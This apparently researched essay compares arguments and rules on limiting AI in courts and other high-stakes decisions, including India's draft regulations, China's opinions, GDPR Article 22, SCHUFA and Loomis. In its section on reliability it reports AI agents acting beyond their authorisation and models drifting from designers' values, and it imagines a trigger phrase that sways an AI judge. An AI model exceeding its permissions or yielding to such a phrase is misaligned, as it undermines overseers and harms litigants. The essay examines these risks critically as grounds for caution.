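Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, knowing that she could face the law she applies may keep a judge from becoming careless or cruel. A machine with nothing to gain from cruelty may not need that restraint, but the people who choose its instructions do, and they can be subject to the law like anyone else.

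Applied strictly, role-reversibility would also rule out many human decision-makers. An official who decides asylum claims is usually a citizen, so she doesn't face deportation herself. A tenured judge is unlikely ever to need the disability benefit whose rules she interprets. If it is enough for them to imagine being in the other person's position, the requirement is much weaker, and a decision-maker who could never face the penalty might also meet it. The argument is strongest for criminal juries, because jurors live under the same criminal law as the defendant.

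### Systems that exceed their authority

The fifth argument, about reliability, is that an institution shouldn't give a system power over people if it can't be sure the system will stay within its limits. In 2026, developers reported that some of their AI agents had done things they weren't authorised to do. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a database.

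How far this applies to a court depends on what the court's system can do. Kentucky's old risk tool could be wrong about a defendant, but it could only add up points. A language model that receives a file and returns a draft can also do little harm until someone uses the draft. An agent that can search police records, send notices and enter orders is much more like the systems in the reports.

The reports are therefore a good reason to restrict what a court's software can access and do. A court could let the software read only the files in the case and require a clerk to issue every order. But a rule that AI may only assist doesn't provide this protection. An assistant with access to every sealed record is more dangerous in this respect than an isolated program that decides parking fines.

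The reports show that developers can't always predict how their systems will behave in unusual situations, so a court that has tested a system on 500 ordinary cases should be slow to assume that it will handle an unusual one well. The reports are weaker evidence about whether a system decides cases correctly.

Systems can also change after testing. At an event covered in Bloomberg Law's *AI can assist human judges but it can’t replace them yet*, the former federal judge Katherine Forrest warned of "model drift", in which a model that once matched its designers' values evolves in ways they find deeply problematic. A court could reduce this risk by continuing to use the version it has tested and repeating the tests before every update.

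Even Volokh regards security as a condition for having AI judges, and he worries about both hackers and people who exploit glitches. If a debt collection company discovered that a certain phrase in its filings made the program rule in its favour, it could use the phrase in thousands of cases before anyone noticed. A human judge may have a similar weakness for a particular kind of argument, but it affects only the cases she hears. Better engineering could resolve all of these concerns, but until it does, they justify caution about any system with broad access.

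### The case against a general limit

Volokh's case for AI judges starts with uses that few people oppose. Courts could first use AI interpreters, if they were as good as human ones, and then AI that drafts opinions for judges to review. If judges almost never had to correct the drafts, he would let the AI decide. Law firms do something similar when they promote a junior lawyer, whose briefs the partners check for years until they decide her work is good enough.

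The test he proposes for this promotion is named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The computer and, say, ten average human performers each carry out ten tasks, and a panel of experts assesses the results without knowing who or what produced them. The computer passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It doesn't have to beat the best judge in the country, because no court could hire enough judges of that quality.

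The panel would judge legal opinions by whether they persuaded it. One objection is that a persuasive opinion can be wrong. Volokh replies that a panel that is persuaded must believe the ruling is correct, and that people have no better way of choosing human judges. His AI judge would also write the best opinion for each side before selecting the more persuasive one, so an opinion would be less likely to be chosen for its eloquence alone. To test the AI's fact-finding, he would use cases in which the testers already know the truth. Courts would need a similar test for bail predictions, because even a very persuasive prediction can be false.

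The comparison with a law firm has two weaknesses. First, a low rate of corrections alone can't justify the promotion, because judges may not have read the drafts closely. Second, a firm promotes one lawyer at a time, while a court system that adopted a single program would be giving every case to the same judge, and any mistake in its reasoning would occur in all of them. A litigant who appealed to another copy of the program would probably get the same answer.

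The benefits could still be large. Volokh lists human prejudices that an AI judge might avoid, including favouritism towards attractive people, lawyers who are friends, and donors to the judge's election campaign. He also expects lower costs and shorter delays, which would help people who can't afford to go to court now. Delay itself can seriously harm a defendant in jail awaiting a hearing or a family waiting for a benefit. Volokh values a judge's oath and sense of responsibility because they help produce fair decisions, so he wouldn't require an oath if a machine's decisions were at least as fair. He accepts that AI judges would generally require changes to the US or state constitutions.

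Limiting AI to advice can also lose the consistency it offers. Kentucky's judges responded differently to the same recommendation, so two defendants with the same score could get different treatment. If the state had applied the recommendation automatically, both defendants would have been treated the same way, though that treatment might have been wrong for both.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the inference that machines would decide better because humans are flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which advocates of automation overlook. At the least, showing that software would do better than judges requires a direct comparison, not just a list of judges' failings. So far, such comparisons favour machines more clearly for predicting missed court dates than for choosing a sentence.

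Huq approaches the question from the other side and asks what could justify a legal right to a human decision. He examines four possible grounds:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- The person affected might have an interest in taking part and giving reasons.
- Machine decisions might be badly reasoned, or fail to treat people as individuals.
- Machine decisions might harm other people or society in general.

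He concludes that none of these supports a general right to a human decision. He also finds the difference between human and machine decisions less clear than it first appears, because people design machine-learning systems and decide how to use them. Such a right is therefore mainly a claim about when a person should be involved, since someone who demands it wants a person to consider her own case as well as design the system that decides it.

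Huq thinks the proper limits on machine decisions are technical. In his view, machines suit decisions that institutions make in large numbers, with enough past data to make useful predictions. This excludes many questions that courts settle at trial, but includes decisions on welfare and hiring and the predictive parts of bail and sentencing. For these decisions, he proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk tool is well calibrated if its predictions match outcomes, so that about 20 of every 100 people it gives a 20% risk of missing court go on to miss it. Huq believes this right would usually be the best way to deal with discrimination, privacy and due process as well.

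One of Huq's examples shows why that may not be enough. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result. Even if a background check were right for 99% of applicants, Taylor would still need a way to get someone to look at her file.

Governments could still recognise a right to a human decision without the single general principle that Huq looked for. Shany (2023) examines how lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights, and its criteria include broad political support as well as moral claims and an analysis of the problem.

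The last objection to a general limit is that it can conceal who really decides. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time it takes to rule on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs the decision if she agrees. If she disagrees, she revises it, and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

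A referee who spent five minutes on each ruling would hardly have time to read a transcript, and only her disagreements would prompt an investigation. The claimant would receive a ruling under the referee's name, with reasons that no person had worked out. This especially weakens the argument from answerability, because the referee could take the blame for a decision she hadn't really made. The law may not prevent this. Tech Policy Press's *Human-in-the-loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that EU data protection law effectively requires human involvement in some automated decisions but gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review.

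Defenders of the limit can fairly reply that Nevada should give its referees more time. Removing the referee would make things worse for claimants whose cases contain mistakes she might have caught. But Green's objection still applies, because a referee's signature on every ruling lets the agency avoid defending the software's error rate in public.

### Which arguments would survive better AI?

Suppose a court had a system that passed Volokh's test, explained its rulings in a way people could check, and never exceeded its authority. The five arguments would fare differently:

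| Argument | Would better AI answer it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Public trust | Partly | Some people would object to an accurate machine too |
| Judgment | No | The machine still wouldn't have lived a human life |
| Answerability | Partly | It could give reasons but couldn't bear blame |
| Shared vulnerability | No | It still couldn't go to prison |
| Reliability | Yes | The need to keep testing it |

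It is hard to justify a single limit on AI for all high-stakes decisions. Concerns about reliability apply to hospitals, welfare offices and courts, but they would weaken as the technology improved. The arguments from judgment and shared vulnerability would still hold, but they are convincing mainly for criminal punishment and similar decisions, and give little reason to require a human to read a scan. Blame is the main exception, since it matters in every setting and no machine can bear it. But an institution can name a person to take the blame without having that person decide each case.

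A general limit can still be reasonable today, because institutions have to use the systems that exist and a legislature might prefer a simple rule to a debate about each use. But if reliability is the reason for the rule, the legislature should say what evidence would lead it to lift it.

### Limits by stakes, by type of question, or by appeal

Several positions lie between having AI only assist and letting it decide whatever it does well. The simplest is to **limit AI by stakes**, so that software can decide a parking fine but not a prison term. Mistakes in small matters are usually easier to correct. But the stakes also depend on the person, since a $200 cut in benefits that annoys one family could get another evicted. Many small decisions can also add up to great harm, as the Robodebt notices did.

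One variation lets AI grant things but not refuse them, as in Kentucky's automatic release programme and Utah's trial of prescription renewals. However, a wrong approval may harm someone else, such as the victim of a crime committed by a released defendant.

Another approach is to **limit AI by type of question**. Software could settle facts and calculations, while people decided what was fair or deserved. Volokh suggests starting with narrow disputes, such as which documents the parties to a lawsuit must hand over, and with arbitration that both sides have agreed to. A consumer group and a business group could choose test cases and the results they expect, then endorse an AI arbitrator only if its answers satisfied both groups. Crootof describes courts in which AI handles low-level complaints, and others in which it assists a judge as a permanent law clerk would.

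Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, warn that dividing work between human and AI judges creates its own problems. One likely problem is that facts and values are hard to separate. For example, an agency may need to know whether two people live together as a couple in order to calculate a benefit. To answer this seemingly factual question, someone has to decide whether it matters more that they share a bed, a bank account or the care of a child. The agency could simplify the question by giving the software a checklist, but it would then be changing the rule without admitting it.

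The third approach is **a right of appeal to a human**. AI could decide first, and anyone who disagreed could ask a person to decide again. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules that govern whole systems. Such a right would have given Catherine Taylor a way to challenge her background check without depending on one conscientious official. People who were content with a quick decision could still accept it.

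Appeals help only the people who make them. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 benefit claims, one in ten claimants appeals, and reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes they see. Only 80 people would get their benefit, and the other 920 would still go without. People who are ill, can't read the letter well or don't know the rules are probably among the least likely to appeal, though they may need the benefit most. To avoid another Robodebt, an agency that relies on appeals would have to search for similar mistakes whenever an appeal succeeded, and correct them for people who never complained.

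The reviewer also has to decide independently. An official who starts an appeal by reading the software's reasons may stay close to them, as participants in Dietvorst's experiment stayed close to the model's predictions. The agency could show her the claimant's evidence first, and the machine's decision only after she had written down her own.

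## How courts and legislatures have written the limit into rules

Lawmakers use three techniques to limit AI: banning particular uses, requiring a person to make the decision in every case, and giving people a right of appeal to a human. A ban protects people even from a careless judge, but only against the uses its wording covers. A rule that a person must decide applies to every case, but a signature may be enough to satisfy it. A right of appeal helps only people who know about it and use it. Many legal texts combine these techniques, so two sets of rules that both describe AI as an assistant can allow very different uses.

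### India's draft court regulations

On June 3, the Supreme Court of India (2026) published draft regulations for every court in the country, including tribunals and commissions that decide cases. Under regulation 4, AI must work "solely in an assistive capacity", and only judicial officers may determine matters of law, fact and justice.

Regulation 16 of the draft creates a presumption in favour of courts adopting AI, and a court that refuses a tool has to record its reasons. With written approval, courts could use AI to transcribe, translate, do legal research, summarise documents and set the order in which they hear cases.

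Regulation 8 makes officials solely accountable for decisions they make with AI's help. They can't excuse a wrong decision by saying the system was opaque or invented a fact. In Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*, former Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud describes a trial court in Andhra Pradesh, India, that relied on four Supreme Court judgments that didn't exist. The Supreme Court treated relying on them as misconduct.

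The same regulation treats AI output as advisory and requires reasonable care to verify it, but the responsible officer may skip verification if she records her reasons. The draft gives no examples of good reasons. Lack of time could become a common one, since Chandrachud puts the average district judge's load at about 2,200 cases. The exception also conflicts with the draft's definition of a "human in the loop", which makes verification mandatory.

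Regulation 20 contains nine prohibitions, which cover five subjects:

- Decisions: a court may not base a judgment, order or finding on an algorithm or AI-generated material alone. AI may not adjudicate or sentence without a human in the loop.
- Predictions about people: AI may not score anyone's risk of fleeing or reoffending, their eligibility for bail or their credibility. It also may not predict or profile the future conduct of parties, accused people, witnesses or lawyers.
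- Opaque systems: courts may not use undisclosed or unexplainable AI where it could materially affect a person's rights or liberty.
- Data and evidence: nobody may train AI on personal data without approval, or submit AI output as independent evidence without disclosing its origin.
- Independence: AI may not monitor judges, lawyers or litigants unless a law specifically allows it. Courts also may not use it in ways that compromise the secrecy of deliberations or judicial independence.

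The draft calls all nine prohibitions absolute, but several contain exceptions. The most important is in the ban on AI sentencing people without a human in the loop, which implies that AI may sentence people if a human is involved. That sounds like AI deciding and a human reviewing the decision. Under the same clause, however, the output is only advisory and needs "independent judicial evaluation". Together with regulation 4, this probably means that a judge has to reach her own sentence, but the draft doesn't specify how independent her evaluation must be. She might study the file first, or only read the software's proposal and find it reasonable.

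The draft also treats the listing of cases as administration, for which it allows lighter checks. Eklavya Dwivedi, an advocate quoted in Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*, thinks AI could make case allocation more transparent, although it would have only the information lawyers chose to put in their pleadings. The order of the list can matter as much as a ruling to a defendant in jail, who stays there longer if software puts his bail application last.

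Someone harmed by a prohibited use could seek a remedy from the court that used the AI. A litigant harmed by an error in a permitted use, such as a mistranslated witness statement, would have to rely on ordinary legal remedies. Chandrachud wants a way for litigants to challenge such errors, training for district judges, and independent audits. The draft instead requires courts to conduct all audits in-house. Litigants may also not know there is anything to challenge, because courts would have to tell them about AI only when it "materially" assists, as The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts* points out.

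None of this was in force by late November 2026. The consultation closed on July 15, and Chief Justice Surya Kant still described the text as a draft on October 1, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). On November 28, Chandrachud was still proposing changes for the final version. Once the text was final, the Chief Justice of India would still have to set a start date for the Supreme Court, and each High Court's chief justice would have to set one for the courts below it. They could also start different provisions on different dates, so the ban on bail scores might apply in one state years before it applied in another.

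### China's "auxiliary" AI

China's Supreme People's Court adopted its principle four years earlier, in *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Article 5 forbids AI to decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, so the limit would not weaken as AI became more reliable. AI's results are for reference only, and users may refuse to use AI or stop using it.

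The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the principle in March 2026. In one sentence of the Supreme People's Court's annual work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), he called for prudent development of AI systems that assist with trials, and said that AI should remain "auxiliary" and that only judges could bear judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) described this as a "red line", but his statement added no ban to those of 2022.

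Judges may have little time to check AI's work. According to the same report, Chinese courts accepted about 37.5 million cases in 2025, 10.8% more than the year before, and still have too many cases for too few staff.

The 2022 opinions and India's draft both limit AI to assistance, but they differ on whether that includes predicting outcomes. The opinions encourage courts to develop AI that recommends similar cases, drafts documents and helps predict the outcome of litigation. India's draft would prohibit AI from predicting the outcome of disputes.

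China also encourages software that warns when rulings depart from the usual standards. A judge can ignore an AI's suggestion, but she may be less willing to do so if another program could flag her ruling to court managers. Article 5 treats these warnings as non-binding reference material too, and they might also expose corrupt or careless judges. India's draft permits software that assesses courts' performance, but not continuous monitoring of individual judges without legal authority.

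In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued further opinions on disputes about AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they guide judges in applying existing law and don't create new law. Litigants who use AI for court filings must check the legal sources it cites, disclose its use and take responsibility for the result. The opinions also tell courts to protect people's right to know and to choose when organisations automate decisions about them, according to the text reproduced in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》*. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 already lets people refuse a decision that significantly affects them if a machine alone made it. China requires a human to decide court cases but relies partly on individuals to object to automated decisions made elsewhere.

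### When a score is already the decision

The EU's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

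In its law on administrative procedure, Germany uses the exception for decisions authorised by law. An agency may issue a fully automated decision, whatever the stakes, if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. Software could therefore calculate a fixed fee, but not decide whether a family's circumstances justify waiving it.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22's limits on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. Human oversight must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

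The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 dealt with a harder case, in which one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and maintained that the bank had made the decision.

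The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to explain the decision properly, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank didn't know how the score worked. The Court of Justice relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It set no threshold, so it is unclear whether it would rule the same way if banks refused 70% of applicants with low scores.

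The judgment could apply well beyond credit. A company that ranks job applicants for employers, or a contractor that scores benefit claims for fraud, may be making the decision in the legal sense even though someone else formally issues it. Article 22 can then protect the person affected at the stage where the outcome is actually decided.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. Companies could then automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, but they would still have to offer human intervention afterwards. This would shift the emphasis from keeping humans in decisions to letting those affected object. The proposal is separate from the amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026.

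The AI Act addresses courts more directly in recital 61, which says that AI can support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law and help judges interpret it, but they don't themselves create duties. The binding rule is Article 14, which requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it.

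Article 14 therefore makes it possible for a judge to disagree, but doesn't require evidence that she ever considers doing so. It also doesn't apply to courts yet, because the July amendments postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as justice and employment from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

### Wisconsin's warnings and California's two rules

The best-known American judgment on risk scores is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the tool's maker kept the calculation secret, and that a tool based on group data denied him an individual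 sentence.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge may consider a score, but must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders, and that some studies suggest the tool may overrate the risk posed by minority offenders.

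The restriction is difficult to enforce. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted that the score hadn't been decisive. A judge may sincerely believe this and be wrong, and the war crimes experiment showed that written reasons don't always reveal what influenced a ruling. Requiring independent reasons gives an appeal court something to examine, but a judge who has already seen "high risk" can usually find facts in the file that support a long sentence.

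California's rule 10.430, in force since September 2025, requires every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must prohibit staff from entering confidential information into public AI systems and require them to take reasonable steps to check AI output for errors and bias. It must also require disclosure if a work provided to the public consists entirely of AI output.

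However, the rule applies to judges only when they are doing work other than deciding cases. A separate, advisory standard covers their rulings. California therefore regulates a court's use of AI to write a newsletter more strictly than a judge's use of AI to draft a ruling. The state may have seen no need for a rule that judges must decide cases, since the law already gives them that power. But no binding state rule sets how closely a judge must read the tentative rulings that software drafts in the Los Angeles pilot.

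In September 2026, California enacted a law barring employers from firing people on an AI's decision alone, after the governor had vetoed a similar bill in October 2025. How much such a law protects workers depends on what counts as "alone". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar question in 2023, when drivers brought claims against Uber for deactivating their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part had been little more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied. If California's courts accepted any signature as human involvement, a worker could still lose her job after the kind of token review that the Dutch court rejected.

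### The claim of a right to a human judge

International bodies have also adopted the principle. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) include human oversight among their principles. The guidelines are not binding on courts, but they may still matter in countries that have no rules of their own and want a model.

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, goes further and claims people have a right to a human judge. Human rights treaties don't state this explicitly. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966, guarantees a hearing by a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal". Its drafters had no reason to specify that the tribunal should be human.

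One can argue that only a person with a conscience can be independent and impartial, or that a hearing requires someone who can understand what the defendant says. Volokh might reply that a machine with no friends or career is more impartial than any human judge. The treaty's wording doesn't settle the question, so Satterthwaite's claim is an interpretation that courts have yet to test. If they accepted it, legislatures could no longer introduce AI judges through ordinary legislation. The right would still not determine how much help a human judge may accept from a machine.

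### The same bail score in India, the EU and the US

Suppose Keith White appears at a bail hearing before a judge whose screen shows a rating of "moderate risk". These rules can differ in how they treat the tool behind that rating.

| Rules | May the judge use the score? | What must she do? | What can White do about the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's draft | No | Assess the risk without it | Ask the same court for a remedy |
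| EU law | Probably, with conditions | Make the decision herself | Object if the machine in effect decided |
| Kentucky's 2011 law | Yes | Consider it | Argue against it in an ordinary bail review |

India's draft defines risk scoring as using AI to give someone a number or a category for their likely behaviour, so hiding the number and showing only "moderate" would not avoid the ban. The ban might not cover Kentucky's old tool, because the draft defines AI as a system that "infers, learns, and generates" predictions from data, and the old tool only added up points. But the definition also mentions algorithms and software in general, so an Indian court could decide either way. The ban would clearly not cover a clerk who added up the same points on paper, even though White would get the same score.

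EU law has a similar gap, since the AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Laws written for AI may therefore miss some of the older statistical tools that courts mostly use.

If the tool does count as AI, its treatment under EU law depends on what it predicts. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover a score for missing a court date, and it probably does not cover a crime score that only supports a judge's assessment of verifiable facts about the alleged offence. Such tools would generally be high-risk systems, subject to duties that start in December 2027.

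Article 22 of the GDPR would not protect White, because the GDPR doesn't cover criminal proceedings. A separate directive for police and criminal justice has a similar rule against decisions based solely on automated processing. If the judge followed the score in almost every case, White's lawyer could argue that the reasoning in SCHUFA also applies to that directive, but the outcome would be uncertain.

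Individual EU countries can be stricter. France's 1978 data protection law, which predates the AI Act by decades, prohibited courts from using an automated personality profile as the basis for a decision that assesses someone's behaviour. That rule would have limited how a French judge could use a bail score.

In the US, the rules vary by state. Kentucky required judges to consider the score. Wisconsin's restrictions in *Loomis* apply to sentencing, so they don't directly cover a bail hearing. Idaho allows scores for bail but requires public access to the information used to build and validate the tool. Under Idaho's rule, White's lawyer could check how the tool weighed his address or pending case, which Loomis could not do.

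The Indian ban is the easiest of these rules to apply, but it may also do the most harm. A judge who can't see a score still has to predict whether White will flee, and in New York an algorithm seemed to make that prediction better than judges did. But the trial in Dane County found that giving the judge such scores didn't reduce her errors, so a ban may do less harm in practice than the algorithm's accuracy suggests. Chandrachud's view is milder than the draft. He believes a score should never determine a person's liberty, but accepts that it may provide some information, which is close to the position in *Loomis*.

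### Which rules test whether a person really decides

Of the rules compared here, only the European ones on solely automated decisions have a developed test of human involvement. The test in the Article 22 guidelines is whether the reviewer could change the result and looked at the relevant data. SCHUFA added another factor, how strongly the decision depends on the score. The UK kept this approach when it rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result. This makes the test clearer, but its consequences are weaker because the Act also relaxed the general ban on automated decisions.

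*Loomis* provides a partial test of whether the judge used her own judgment, because an appeal court can check whether she gave independent reasons. India's draft requires independent evaluation without defining it, and its yearly audits examine the software, not the judge. China holds the judge responsible, which gives her a motive to check the output, but there is no way to find out whether she did. The AI Act checks that oversight is possible, and California's rule 10.430 concerns the accuracy of what court staff produce.

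Even the European test is hard to apply with the records most institutions keep. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that staff simply follow the machine, since the Dane County judge's decisions usually matched the tool's recommendation even when she hadn't seen it.

A test based only on agreement could also lead a lender to tell its staff to reject the score more often, whether or not they had good reason to, to show that they were in charge. If the score was accurate, more applicants would get the wrong decision, while the lender's human involvement would look more meaningful on paper. A regulator would learn more by asking which documents the reviewer opened and how long she spent on them.
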